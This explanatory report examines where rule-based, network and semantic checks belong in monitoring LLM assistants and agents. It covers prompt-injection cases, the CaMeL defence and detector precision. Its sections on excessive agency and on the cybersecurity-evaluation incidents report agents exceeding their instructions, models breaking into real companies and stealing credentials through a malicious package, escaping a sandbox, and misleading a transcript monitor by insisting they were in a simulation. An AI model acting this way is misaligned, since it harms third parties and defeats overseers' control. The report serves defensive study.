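# Where semantic analysis should sit in security monitoring for LLM deployments

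## What is there to monitor in an LLM deployment, and what is semantic analysis?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text, the prompt, one small piece (a token) at a time. Companies now connect LLMs to their mail, documents and internal software, so that employees can ask questions in plain English and get answers from company files, or have the software carry out tasks. Security staff have to monitor these systems like any other, but their older tools check the form of traffic. A firewall compares a connection with a list of permitted destinations, and a scanner compares a message with patterns of known attacks. With an LLM, harm often comes from an ordinary sentence, and whether that sentence is harmful depends on what it means and who wrote it. Semantic analysis is the attempt to judge what a text or action is meant to achieve, usually with another trained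 model. It takes time and money and makes mistakes, so an organisation has to choose where to use it.

### The path of a request

An employee might ask an assistant to find what a supplier wrote about a late delivery and to add a call with the supplier to the calendar. The assistant can read the employee's email and make tool calls, which are the model's requests to run a command, query a service or change a file. The program around the model, known as the harness, carries out these requests. Between the keyboard and the calendar entry, the employee's request passes several observation points, which are places where a monitor can read traffic or actions.

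The sentence leaves the laptop inside an encrypted connection. A network firewall at the edge of the company uses port numbers, protocols and other traffic patterns, according to TechTarget's *LLM firewalls emerge as a new AI security layer*. It can identify the sending machine, the destination, the time and the volume of data, but it can't read the words. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that infers the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets while the answer streams back. A rough topic is useful to an eavesdropper, but it doesn't tell a defender whether an email contains a concealed instruction. A web application firewall sits where the encryption ends, so it has access to the message content, but it inspects that content for signs of code injection and similar attacks on software, which a polite English sentence doesn't contain.

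The next place to monitor is the gateway, a proxy through which the organisation's requests to language models pass. The prompt and answer are both available there in plain text, along with the identity of the user or application. What the gateway receives depends on where it sits. A gateway between the employee and the application receives only what the employee typed, while one between the application and the model receives everything the application has added, often including the whole conversation. Products do not always use everything they receive. Rik Turner, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that many current LLM firewalls analyse each prompt individually, and may therefore struggle with an attacker who manipulates the model gradually over several turns.

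The application then assembles the full prompt: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the employee's question, and the emails that a search has found. Adding search results in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets strangers' text into the prompt. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant of this kind. The normal search pulled in an outsider's email containing instructions that made the assistant put confidential data into its answer, without the employee clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, and Microsoft repaired it before publication and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. A monitor that read only the employee's question would have missed the attack. The application has a record of where each passage came from while it assembles the prompt, but the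 result is one long text with whatever markers the application has added.

While the model runs, it computes long lists of numbers for every token, called its activations or internal state. Whoever operates the model can read these numbers, but a company that rents access to someone else's model normally cannot.

The answer is again plain text, and a monitor can search it for confidential data or suspicious links before the employee gets it. But the text does not show how other software will treat it. In the Copilot case, the program that displayed the answer fetched an image automatically, and the request for that image carried the data out.

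A tool call is more concrete, since it specifies an action and its arguments, such as the calendar, time and invitees for a meeting. A monitor can read the whole call before it runs. To tell whether the employee wanted the action, the monitor also needs to read the conversation.

Once the harness carries out a call, the operating system starts processes, opens files and makes outbound connections. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can record these events but not the reasons for them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. For example, application logs show that an agent (a model that acts through tools in a loop) successfully ran a script, and system logs show that a shell wrote to a file, but neither shows that text on a web page had diverted the agent from its task. The AgentSight tool captures prompts and answers inside the machine,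 before encryption or after decryption, and links them to system events by process ancestry, closeness in time and matching arguments. In a staged attack, it merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model then judged that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. In the developers' own tests, the tool slowed three coding tasks by 2.9 percent on average.

Such links break when an action is delayed. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that schedules a job, which the system runs an hour later in a process unrelated to the agent. They attach a label to each file and connection the agent touches, so that the later event can still be traced to the original prompt. They measured slowdowns of 4.5 to 8 percent. The tool traced both of their test cases correctly, but they have not yet measured how often it makes a false link or misses a real one.

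No single monitoring position covers everything. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can reach its effect, and compares eight arrangements of controls. A plain gateway in front of remote tool servers has the full content of each call that crosses it, but it is guaranteed to check only one of the 15 paths. Whether it checks a few others depends on the wiring. The agent can also start local programs or open connections directly. A kernel monitor can in principle cover every path except actions that stay within the harness's own memory, but it records no message content. Five of the paths are not covered by any arrangement without a kernel monitor. Most of these findings come from reasoning about the designs, since the test workload exercised only four of the paths.

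Everything recorded at these points can end up in logs, which many organisations collect in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, where analysts correlate events and alerts. Logs offer the widest view because they can show prompts, answers, tool calls and system events together. But they contain only what somebody chose to record, and they arrive after the fact. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C suggests recording the model's tool use and potentially its full input and output.

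### What can go wrong

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, so the user is the attacker. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into, for example, a customer service chatbot. In the indirect form, the instructions are in a document, web page or tool result, and the user is the victim, as in the Copilot case. The same mechanism can work without malice. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) list of LLM risks, gives the example of a company that puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI. An applicant who pastes the advertisement into a model triggers the instruction without knowing it.

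Data leakage can result from an injection, but it can also happen without an attacker, as when employees enter personal data or passwords into a model and the system later exposes that information to other users.

An agent can also exceed its authority without being attacked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about a coding agent, separates overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed similar behaviour on third-party websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*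 recounts one case in which evaluators had told a model to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A scan for hostile text would have found nothing in any of these cases.

OWASP calls the weakness behind such damage excessive agency. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it to include harmful actions regardless of what made the model malfunction. Its example resembles the assistant with the mailbox. A tool installed to summarise mail can also send it, so one malicious incoming email can make the assistant search the inbox and forward its contents.

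The ranking of these threats is less certain than the published lists suggest. In OWASP's 2026 edition, practitioners ranked prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third, up from sixth. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that injection would not have made the top ten by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had seldom tried. The safer conclusion for an organisation choosing its checks is that injection deserves a defence, but that this defence alone would miss much of what goes wrong.

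### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Older software had a version of the injection problem, which programmers have largely solved. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a field meant for something else, such as a name. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name to the database separately so that it never interprets the name as a command, whatever characters the name contains.

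A language model receives the developer's instructions, an employee's question and a supplier's email as one sequence of tokens, and it processes all of them the same way, by predicting what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind SQL injection has. Developers mark parts of a prompt with role tags, which show whether text comes from the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train the model to give some roles more authority than others. But the tags are part of the same sequence, and training gives the model only a tendency to follow them.

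Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weak the habit can be. They wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained a small classifier on a model's internal state to recognise which tag surrounded each token. Then they gave the model a conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. With correct tags, the classifier gave an average probability of 85 percent that these passages were the model's reasoning. The passages' style outweighed their tags, since the average was still 83 percent with no tags and 85 percent with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words.

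Training gives some protection. In a test where a web page told an agent to send away a secret file, most of the models fell for a standard injection in 0 to 2 percent of attempts. When the page also imitated the model's own reasoning, the attack succeeded in 56 to 70 percent of attempts. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that models have memorised familiar attacks and do not reliably track where text comes from. Whether or not they are right, training does not guarantee that a model will separate instructions from other text, so a company that needs more certainty has to add checks outside the model's own judgement.

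### Rules, connections and meaning

A rule-based control applies a fixed test, such as a pattern, an allowlist or a permission, and gives the same result on the same input every time. One example is a rule that an assistant may not send mail outside the company. A network-level control looks at a connection's destination, volume, rate or identity and does not interpret the content. Both are predictable, but neither can tell a routine reply to a supplier from one that gives away the company's price list. A semantic check can try to tell them apart, and it has some chance of recognising an attack in new wording. However, its result is an estimate, so it can miss an attack or flag a harmless message.

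The simplest form of semantic analysis uses text embeddings. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, learns which lists tend to come from harmful passages. This takes little enough compute to run on a lot of traffic. But because the whole passage is compressed into one list, a single harmful sentence in a long email may barely change the list.

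Guard models are language models, usually fairly small, that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) for classification. Llama Guard, a well-known example, classifies a model's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that an agent with tools also needs checks on tool arguments and their later effects, which a guard for conversation does not provide.

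A general model can also do the job, acting as a judge with written criteria. In Anthropic's coding agent, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the user authorised the next action. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive rationale cannot sway the decision. Such a judge can apply a new policy as soon as it is written, but it is usually the slowest and most expensive option.

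The classifier in the gardening experiment belongs to another family, activation probes, which read the protected model's internal state while it runs. A probe adds little computation because the model has already produced the values it reads. Ye and colleagues used a probe to measure a model's confusion about roles before it wrote anything. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where the probe measured the least confusion and 70 percent where it measured the most. They built the probe to explain attacks, not to stop them, and using such a probe requires access to the model's internals.

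### Before the action or after it

An inline check can prevent harm because it must finish before the request, answer or action goes ahead. Every user has to wait for it, and the wait depends partly on where the check sits. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that output checks take more time and computation than input checks because they depend on the model's output and have more data to process. Asynchronous review happens afterwards, so it can take minutes to examine a whole session and raise an alert, but it cannot prevent the action.

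AI companies use both on their own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects a model trying to escape a test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran monitors over transcripts of past tests. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes after they end. In the Copilot case, a review half an hour later would have been too late to save the data, which left as soon as the answer appeared on the screen, but early enough to find the email and look for other victims.

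### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 tool calls, of which 100 are harmful. The counts here are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The remaining 20 percent is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 278, or about 29 percent. An analyst who opened every alert would find nothing wrong in about seven out of ten, even with a false-positive rate of 2 percent. Precision is this low because only 1 percent of the traffic is harmful. That share is called the base rate, and precision falls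 as attacks become rarer. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, does not reveal this problem, since this detector scores 97.8 percent and one that never flagged anything would score 99 percent.

Published figures often cover only some of these measures. Anthropic, for instance, measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls and recall on a separate set of 52 dangerous ones. This is a sensible way to obtain both rates when real incidents are scarce, but calculating precision also requires knowing how common dangerous calls are in daily use. The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per session. If errors are independent, a 2 percent false-positive rate per tool call gives a harmless session of 100 calls an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

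An organisation that deploys the assistant with the mailbox therefore has to decide which checks to run at each observation point, what order to run them in, and which ones may block a request, an answer or an action instead of only reporting it.

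## What can rules and network controls decide without reading for meaning?

The assistant with the mailbox has to read mail and write calendar entries, but it doesn't need to send mail. If its developers withhold that permission, an attacker who emails it instructions to forward the inbox will fail, whether or not a detector notices the email. The main argument for rule-based and network-level controls is that they limit what the model can do, however an attacker persuades it.

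### Limiting the damage

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. An outbound allowlist names the destinations a machine may connect to and blocks all others. A sandbox isolates a program from the files and network of the machine it runs on. A rate limit caps how often an action can happen.

These controls limit harm to different degrees. If the assistant may send mail only within the company, an attacker could still use it to deceive employees, but not to send the price list to a competitor. A cap of 20 messages an hour would slow a mass mailing, but wouldn't prevent a single message from leaking a password.

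*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends deterministic controls wherever developers can express a security property outside the model. Its examples include read-only defaults, transaction limits and human approval for irreversible operations. These controls are auditable and work even when the model reasons badly under attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also points deployers to sandboxes and least privilege. Some coding agents have such limits. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), OpenAI's Codex by default runs each task in a container with no access to the host's files or network, and Claude Code starts in read-only mode and prompts the user before it writes anything.

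In his December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C makes a broader case for controls outside the model. He compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its greater privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable" because it has no firm boundary between instructions and data. He therefore advises designers to plan for some injections to succeed, in which case an attacker could at worst do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. He wants designers to focus on non-LLM safeguards that constrain the system's actions, not only on keeping malicious text away from the model. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use of an LLM.

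David C is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. This argument is weaker against trained classifiers, which can recognise some rewordings, though only measurement can show how many. He also warns against products whose sellers promise to stop prompt injection altogether. He still supports some detection, and recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right. Refused calls are therefore useful evidence, and recording them requires no judgement about meaning.

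The NCSC has since repeated the advice for agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC recommends giving agents the minimum access they need for the shortest time. The magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that interim advice from August 2026 adds sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access.

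It is hard to determine the minimum permissions an agent needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that administrators usually write least-privilege policies for programs with fixed tasks, whereas an agent's task changes with every request. A fixed set of permissions will be too broad for most requests or too narrow for some, and nobody has a reliable way to translate each English request into exact permissions.

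David C mentions a simple rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the assistant would lose access to the employee's calendar as soon as it opened the supplier's email, because the supplier has no right to edit that calendar. The assistant then couldn't add the call that the employee had asked it to add after reading the email.

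### How CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is an attempt to keep this protection and still complete the task. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models. The privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted text, and the quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, both describe the steps. For the request about the late delivery, they might look like this:

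1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which searches for the supplier's messages, obtains a summary and a suggested time for the call, creates the calendar entry and returns the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps the emails in a variable whose contents the privileged model never receives.
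3. The program hands the emails to the quarantined model, which returns the summary and the time in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. The suggested time, for example, carries a label showing that it came from the supplier's email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

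Suppose the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the inbox. Only the quarantined model reads the email, and that model can't call tools. The program has no forwarding step, and the email can't add one because the program's control flow (which actions it can take and in what order) was fixed before any untrusted text arrived. But if the program contains a choice between two actions, the email may still influence which one runs.

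The attacker can also change the data. If the program takes the address for the calendar invitation from the email, the attacker can supply a false one. Labels and policies are meant to prevent this, but somebody has to choose the policies. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent looks up Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him a message. A policy against untrusted recipients would stop the message whether an attacker had planted the address or Bob had posted his real one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) has an example with a looser policy, which accepts a recipient from an untrusted email as long as the subject and body are trusted. It lets the agent finish the task, but would also allow a message to a planted address. The interpreter enforces either policy exactly, but neither policy establishes whether the address is really Bob's.

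CaMeL also doesn't check whether the summary is true, so a dishonest supplier could still get the assistant to report that the delivery was on time.

### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. Putting each agent under CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for handling a tool's output before anyone has seen it. The researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool to get reasonable results. They also ran CaMeL without any security policies, so these losses come from the separation alone. Adding policies could reduce the share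 of completed tasks further.

CaMeL is also slow and uses many tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than filters, because a task can require writing a program, regenerating it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model. A sponsored 2026 SC Media article, *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, states that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL.

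Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. CaMeL reduced the average success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent, with most of the improvement coming from two older models. With GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent, whereas GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to attacks that adapt to their target, which the benchmark doesn't include. The researchers note that adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large test. A company using the strongest models would therefore adopt CaMeL mainly to protect against attacks this benchmark doesn't cover.

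The attacks that still worked all passed through a gap between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a team of agents to send a summary of job applications to a colleague. The first agent retrieved the applications from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent kept this text away from its own planner but pasted the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and emailed the data to an outsider as well as the colleague. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the label showing where the text came from was lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack succeeded after that, but task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points.

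### What happens when someone writes more rules

CaMeL's policies depend on where data came from. A more common kind of rule compares the text of an action with patterns of dangerous commands. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tests the limits of such rules. The system checks each of an agent's actions before it runs, then allows it, allows it with a warning, sends it to a person for review or blocks it.

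Yang divides threats into lexical and semantic ones. A lexical threat contains a recognisable piece of dangerous text, such as a command that deletes the whole file system or a private key written into a program. A semantic threat looks like a harmless action and differs from it only in destination, content, scope or purpose. Yang argues that rules can handle lexical threats but fail on semantic ones "by construction", and that writing more rules therefore won't help.

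To test this, Yang collected 189 actions unlike those the rules were written for. A second person labelled them without seeing the first labels, and the two sets agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). AgentTrust's 170 existing rules gave the right verdict on 48 percent. Yang then used separate development examples to write more rules for cloud services and software pipelines. Accuracy rose to 56 percent. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in each category, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge for comparison.

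| Category | Yang's label | Existing rules | With added rules | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands that persist | Lexical | 73 | 77 | 82 |
| File system and configuration | Mixed | 50 | 58 | 79 |
| Cloud identities and secrets | Mixed | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Outbound network traffic | Semantic | 52 | 65 | 83 |
| Build pipelines and infrastructure | Semantic | 36 | 48 | 96 |
| Software packages | Semantic | 50 | 50 | 80 |
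| Monitoring, with difficult harmless cases | Semantic | 59 | 59 | 78 |
| Databases | Semantic | 29 | 29 | 86 |
| All | | 48 | 56 | 85 |

The added rules made no difference in three semantic categories, which Yang takes as proof of a structural limit. But two other categories labeled semantic, network traffic and build pipelines, improved by 13 and 12 points. Overall accuracy also understates the benefit of the new rules. The share of dangerous actions that the system missed fell from 52.9 to 33.3 percent, while the false-positive rate stayed at 22.4 percent. If the set contained 87 dangerous and 58 harmless actions, which would fit these rates, the new rules caught 17 more dangerous actions with no additional false alarms. The rules were worth adding, though the system still missed a third of the dangerous actions.

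The best model judges did much better. Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict on 85.2 percent of the 189 actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 84.1 percent and GPT-5.5 on 83.6 percent. These three missed between 1.1 and 4.6 percent of the dangerous actions. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 75.7 percent and missed 11.5 percent of the dangerous actions, five times as many as Sonnet. This seems inconsistent with Yang's statement that a stronger model improves only precision. A DeepSeek model scored 69.8 percent and flagged 31 percent of the harmless actions.

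Yang also tested 630 actions from an earlier benchmark, after developers had updated the rules in response to it. On this familiar traffic, the rules did better than the judges this time, with 95.4 percent accuracy compared with at most 91.0 percent for any judge alone. The best result came from a hybrid in which the judge can make a rule's verdict stricter but never more lenient, and only when the judge's stated confidence exceeds a threshold. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, accuracy rose to 98.3 percent, the false-positive rate stayed at 2.1 percent, and missed dangerous actions fell from about 21 to 3 out of 344.

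The same arrangement reached only about 78 percent on the 189 unfamiliar actions, against about 85 percent for the judge alone, because the judge could not cancel the rules' many false alarms. An organisation that wants to put a judge behind its rules therefore needs to know how those rules perform on its own traffic. If the rules are often wrong, the judge should be able to overrule them.

Yang's system can also turn a new lexical threat found by the judge into a rule, so the judge isn't needed the next time. For semantic threats, reusing the verdict on the most similar past action gave the right answer only about 58 percent of the time, close to guessing, because harmful actions and their harmless counterparts look alike. Showing the judge similar past cases worked better, raising accuracy on 98 semantic actions from 70 to 84 percent, provided that two judges had agreed on each stored case.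 In a simulation of both methods, the share of actions that went to the judge fell from 50 to 44 percent.

Yang is the study's only author and built the system it evaluates. All three collections are curated, and about half of the unfamiliar one consists of semantic attacks, far more than an ordinary company would see. The simulation covered 45,000 actions and never blocked a harmless one outright, but it replayed recorded verdicts from a much smaller collection. Yang set the confidence thresholds by hand for each model provider. The results are good evidence that a capable judge can recognise attacks that pattern rules miss, but they give little indication of how many false alarms the judge or the rules would raise in daily use.

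### Could a better rule separate the two uploads?

One of Yang's examples compares two uploads made with the same command-line tool. In the harmless one, an agent sends anonymised usage figures to its team's telemetry service. In the harmful one, it sends cloud credentials to an attacker's server. A rule that matches only the tool's name has to allow both or block both.

But the two requests have different destinations, and the destination is a plain field in the request. An outbound allowlist that includes the telemetry service would permit the first upload and block the second, without any analysis of the agent's intent. So this pair doesn't support the claim that rules inherently fail.

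An attacker could respond by using a permitted destination. In Yang's next example, an agent either uploads finished software to the company's approved storage service or sends stolen secrets to an attacker-controlled location on the same service. An allowlist of host names would permit both. A stricter rule that named the company's own account and folder would allow the software upload and block the theft, as long as the attacker couldn't read from or write to that folder.

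A rule could also use provenance, the record of where data came from. For example, it could block any upload whose content derives from a credentials file. CaMeL's labels could support such a rule, and AgentLoupe's labels on files and connections could help where an agent runs commands directly. But the agent may have to read a credential to log in to the storage service, and a coarse tracking system would then mark the legitimate upload too. Language models make this harder because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, they mix all their inputs. Once a model has read a secret, a cautious system has to treat everything the model writes afterwards as possibly containing that secret, so the rule would catch the theft but also block a lot of harmless work.

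Yang's hardest pair involves an agent that retrieves a stored password, either to repair a failing service or to steal the password. The two commands can be identical, so Yang correctly concludes that no function of the text can tell them apart. A model judge that reads only the command can't distinguish them either. It needs context, such as what the user asked for, but a rule can use some kinds of context too. For example, it could require an open repair ticket. Nikolaou and colleagues have a similar policy for security teams, under which an agent may disconnect a machine from the network only after the incident response team has approved it.

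A narrower version of Yang's claim is correct. Rules that match only the text of an action can't separate actions with the same text. Rules that also use destinations, provenance or approvals can separate many of them, if somebody collects that data and keeps it correct. Neither kind of rule can decide cases where nobody can specify the relevant facts in advance. For example, an employee may be allowed to send a customer a project summary, but whether a particular summary reveals the company's negotiating position depends on what it says.

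Software supply chains have a similar division. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) studies attacks on skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and tools for agents. Exact checks can detect a missing signature, a file changed after signing, or the return of an older version with a known flaw. But an attacker can publish a correctly signed skill with a misleading description. The signature proves who published the skill and that nobody has altered it, but not that the description is accurate.

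### What encryption hides from the network

A destination rule can only use the information available where it runs. Content is encrypted at the edge of the network, so a sensor there could block the upload to the attacker's own server but couldn't distinguish between two folders at the same storage service. To apply the stricter rule, a company would need a monitor with access to the plain text, or a storage provider that enforces the restriction itself.

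A sensor can still react to unusual volumes of data, such as several gigabytes from a machine that normally sends a few kilobytes of telemetry per minute. But a stolen password is too small to stand out, and a patient attacker can send a larger file in small pieces.

Allowlists have to permit some destinations that outsiders can write to, such as code repositories, package registries and file-sharing services. A connection to one of these reveals little about its purpose, because the sensor records the same host name whether a registry supplies an ordinary library or a malicious one.

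### When the isolation is misconfigured

A network rule also has to be in place. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, cybersecurity tests in which a model tries to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

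The four incidents involved seven test runs and four models. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Over roughly an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The package sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. A rule limiting where the scanner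 could connect would have had to allow PyPI, so it couldn't have kept the package out. But if the rule had blocked every other destination, the credentials might not have left the scanner.

Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. In July the company described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. A closed network would have prevented the break-ins regardless of how much the models were at fault.

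Anthropic later tried semantic monitors on the records, with less uniform results. Anthropic reports that the classifier it now uses to block escapes from test environments caught the behaviour reliably. The classifier in Claude Code, which checks any action that no explicit rule already allows, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal model's. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A network block would have worked the same way regardless of what the model wrote.

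The weakness of the network isolation was that everyone assumed it was in place. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It says that checking every internet path before the tests and reading the network logs more thoroughly would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The company now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin.

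Even a correctly configured sandbox can fail. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Checking the configuration wouldn't have revealed that flaw, so an organisation also needs a way to notice when a model gets out.

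After the incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that detection after the fact would not be enough and called for real-time oversight. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions themselves. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January. The company found the missing transcripts in August while assembling records for an outside investigation.

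## How often is a semantic detector right on ordinary traffic?

The hypothetical detector that examined 10,000 tool calls had a precision of 29 percent at a base rate of 1 percent. A formula gives its precision at any other base rate.

### From error rates to precision

Let p be the base rate, T the recall and F the false-positive rate. Among N items, pN are harmful, and the detector flags pTN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it flags (1 − p)FN of those. The correct flags divided by all flags give the precision, and N cancels out:

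precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives a form that is easier to use:

correct alerts per false alert = (T / F) × (p / (1 − p))

The invented detector had 80 percent recall and a 2 percent false-positive rate, so its T/F ratio is 40. With one harmful call for every 99 harmless ones, it raises 40/99, or about 0.4, correct alerts for each false one, which again gives a precision of 29 percent.

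In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, to detect prompt injections and calculated the detector's precision at three base rates. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Precision | Correct alerts per false alert | Implied T/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.893 | 8.3 | 75 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.431 | 0.76 | 75 |
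| 1 in 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 75 |

Every row describes the same detector. Its ratio of 75 would fit a recall of about 98 percent and a false-positive rate of about 1.3 percent. Even with rates this good, only one alert in 14 is correct when one input in a thousand is an attack.

Better recall would hardly help, since raising it from 98 to 100 percent increases the ratio of recall to false-positive rate only from 75 to 77. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth at the same recall would raise precision from 7 to 43 percent. For half of the alerts to be correct at this base rate, the ratio has to reach 999, so even a detector that catches every attack needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent or lower.

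Few organisations know their own base rate. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) assumes that 1 percent of an agent's tool outputs carry an attack. The paper describes this rate as higher than estimates for web pages, citing *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), and close to an estimate for job applicants' CVs. The rate can also change quickly, since one malicious email campaign could multiply it for a day.

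### Harmless text that resembles an attack

The false-positive rate also varies with the harmless text the detector reads, and Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench largely to measure this.

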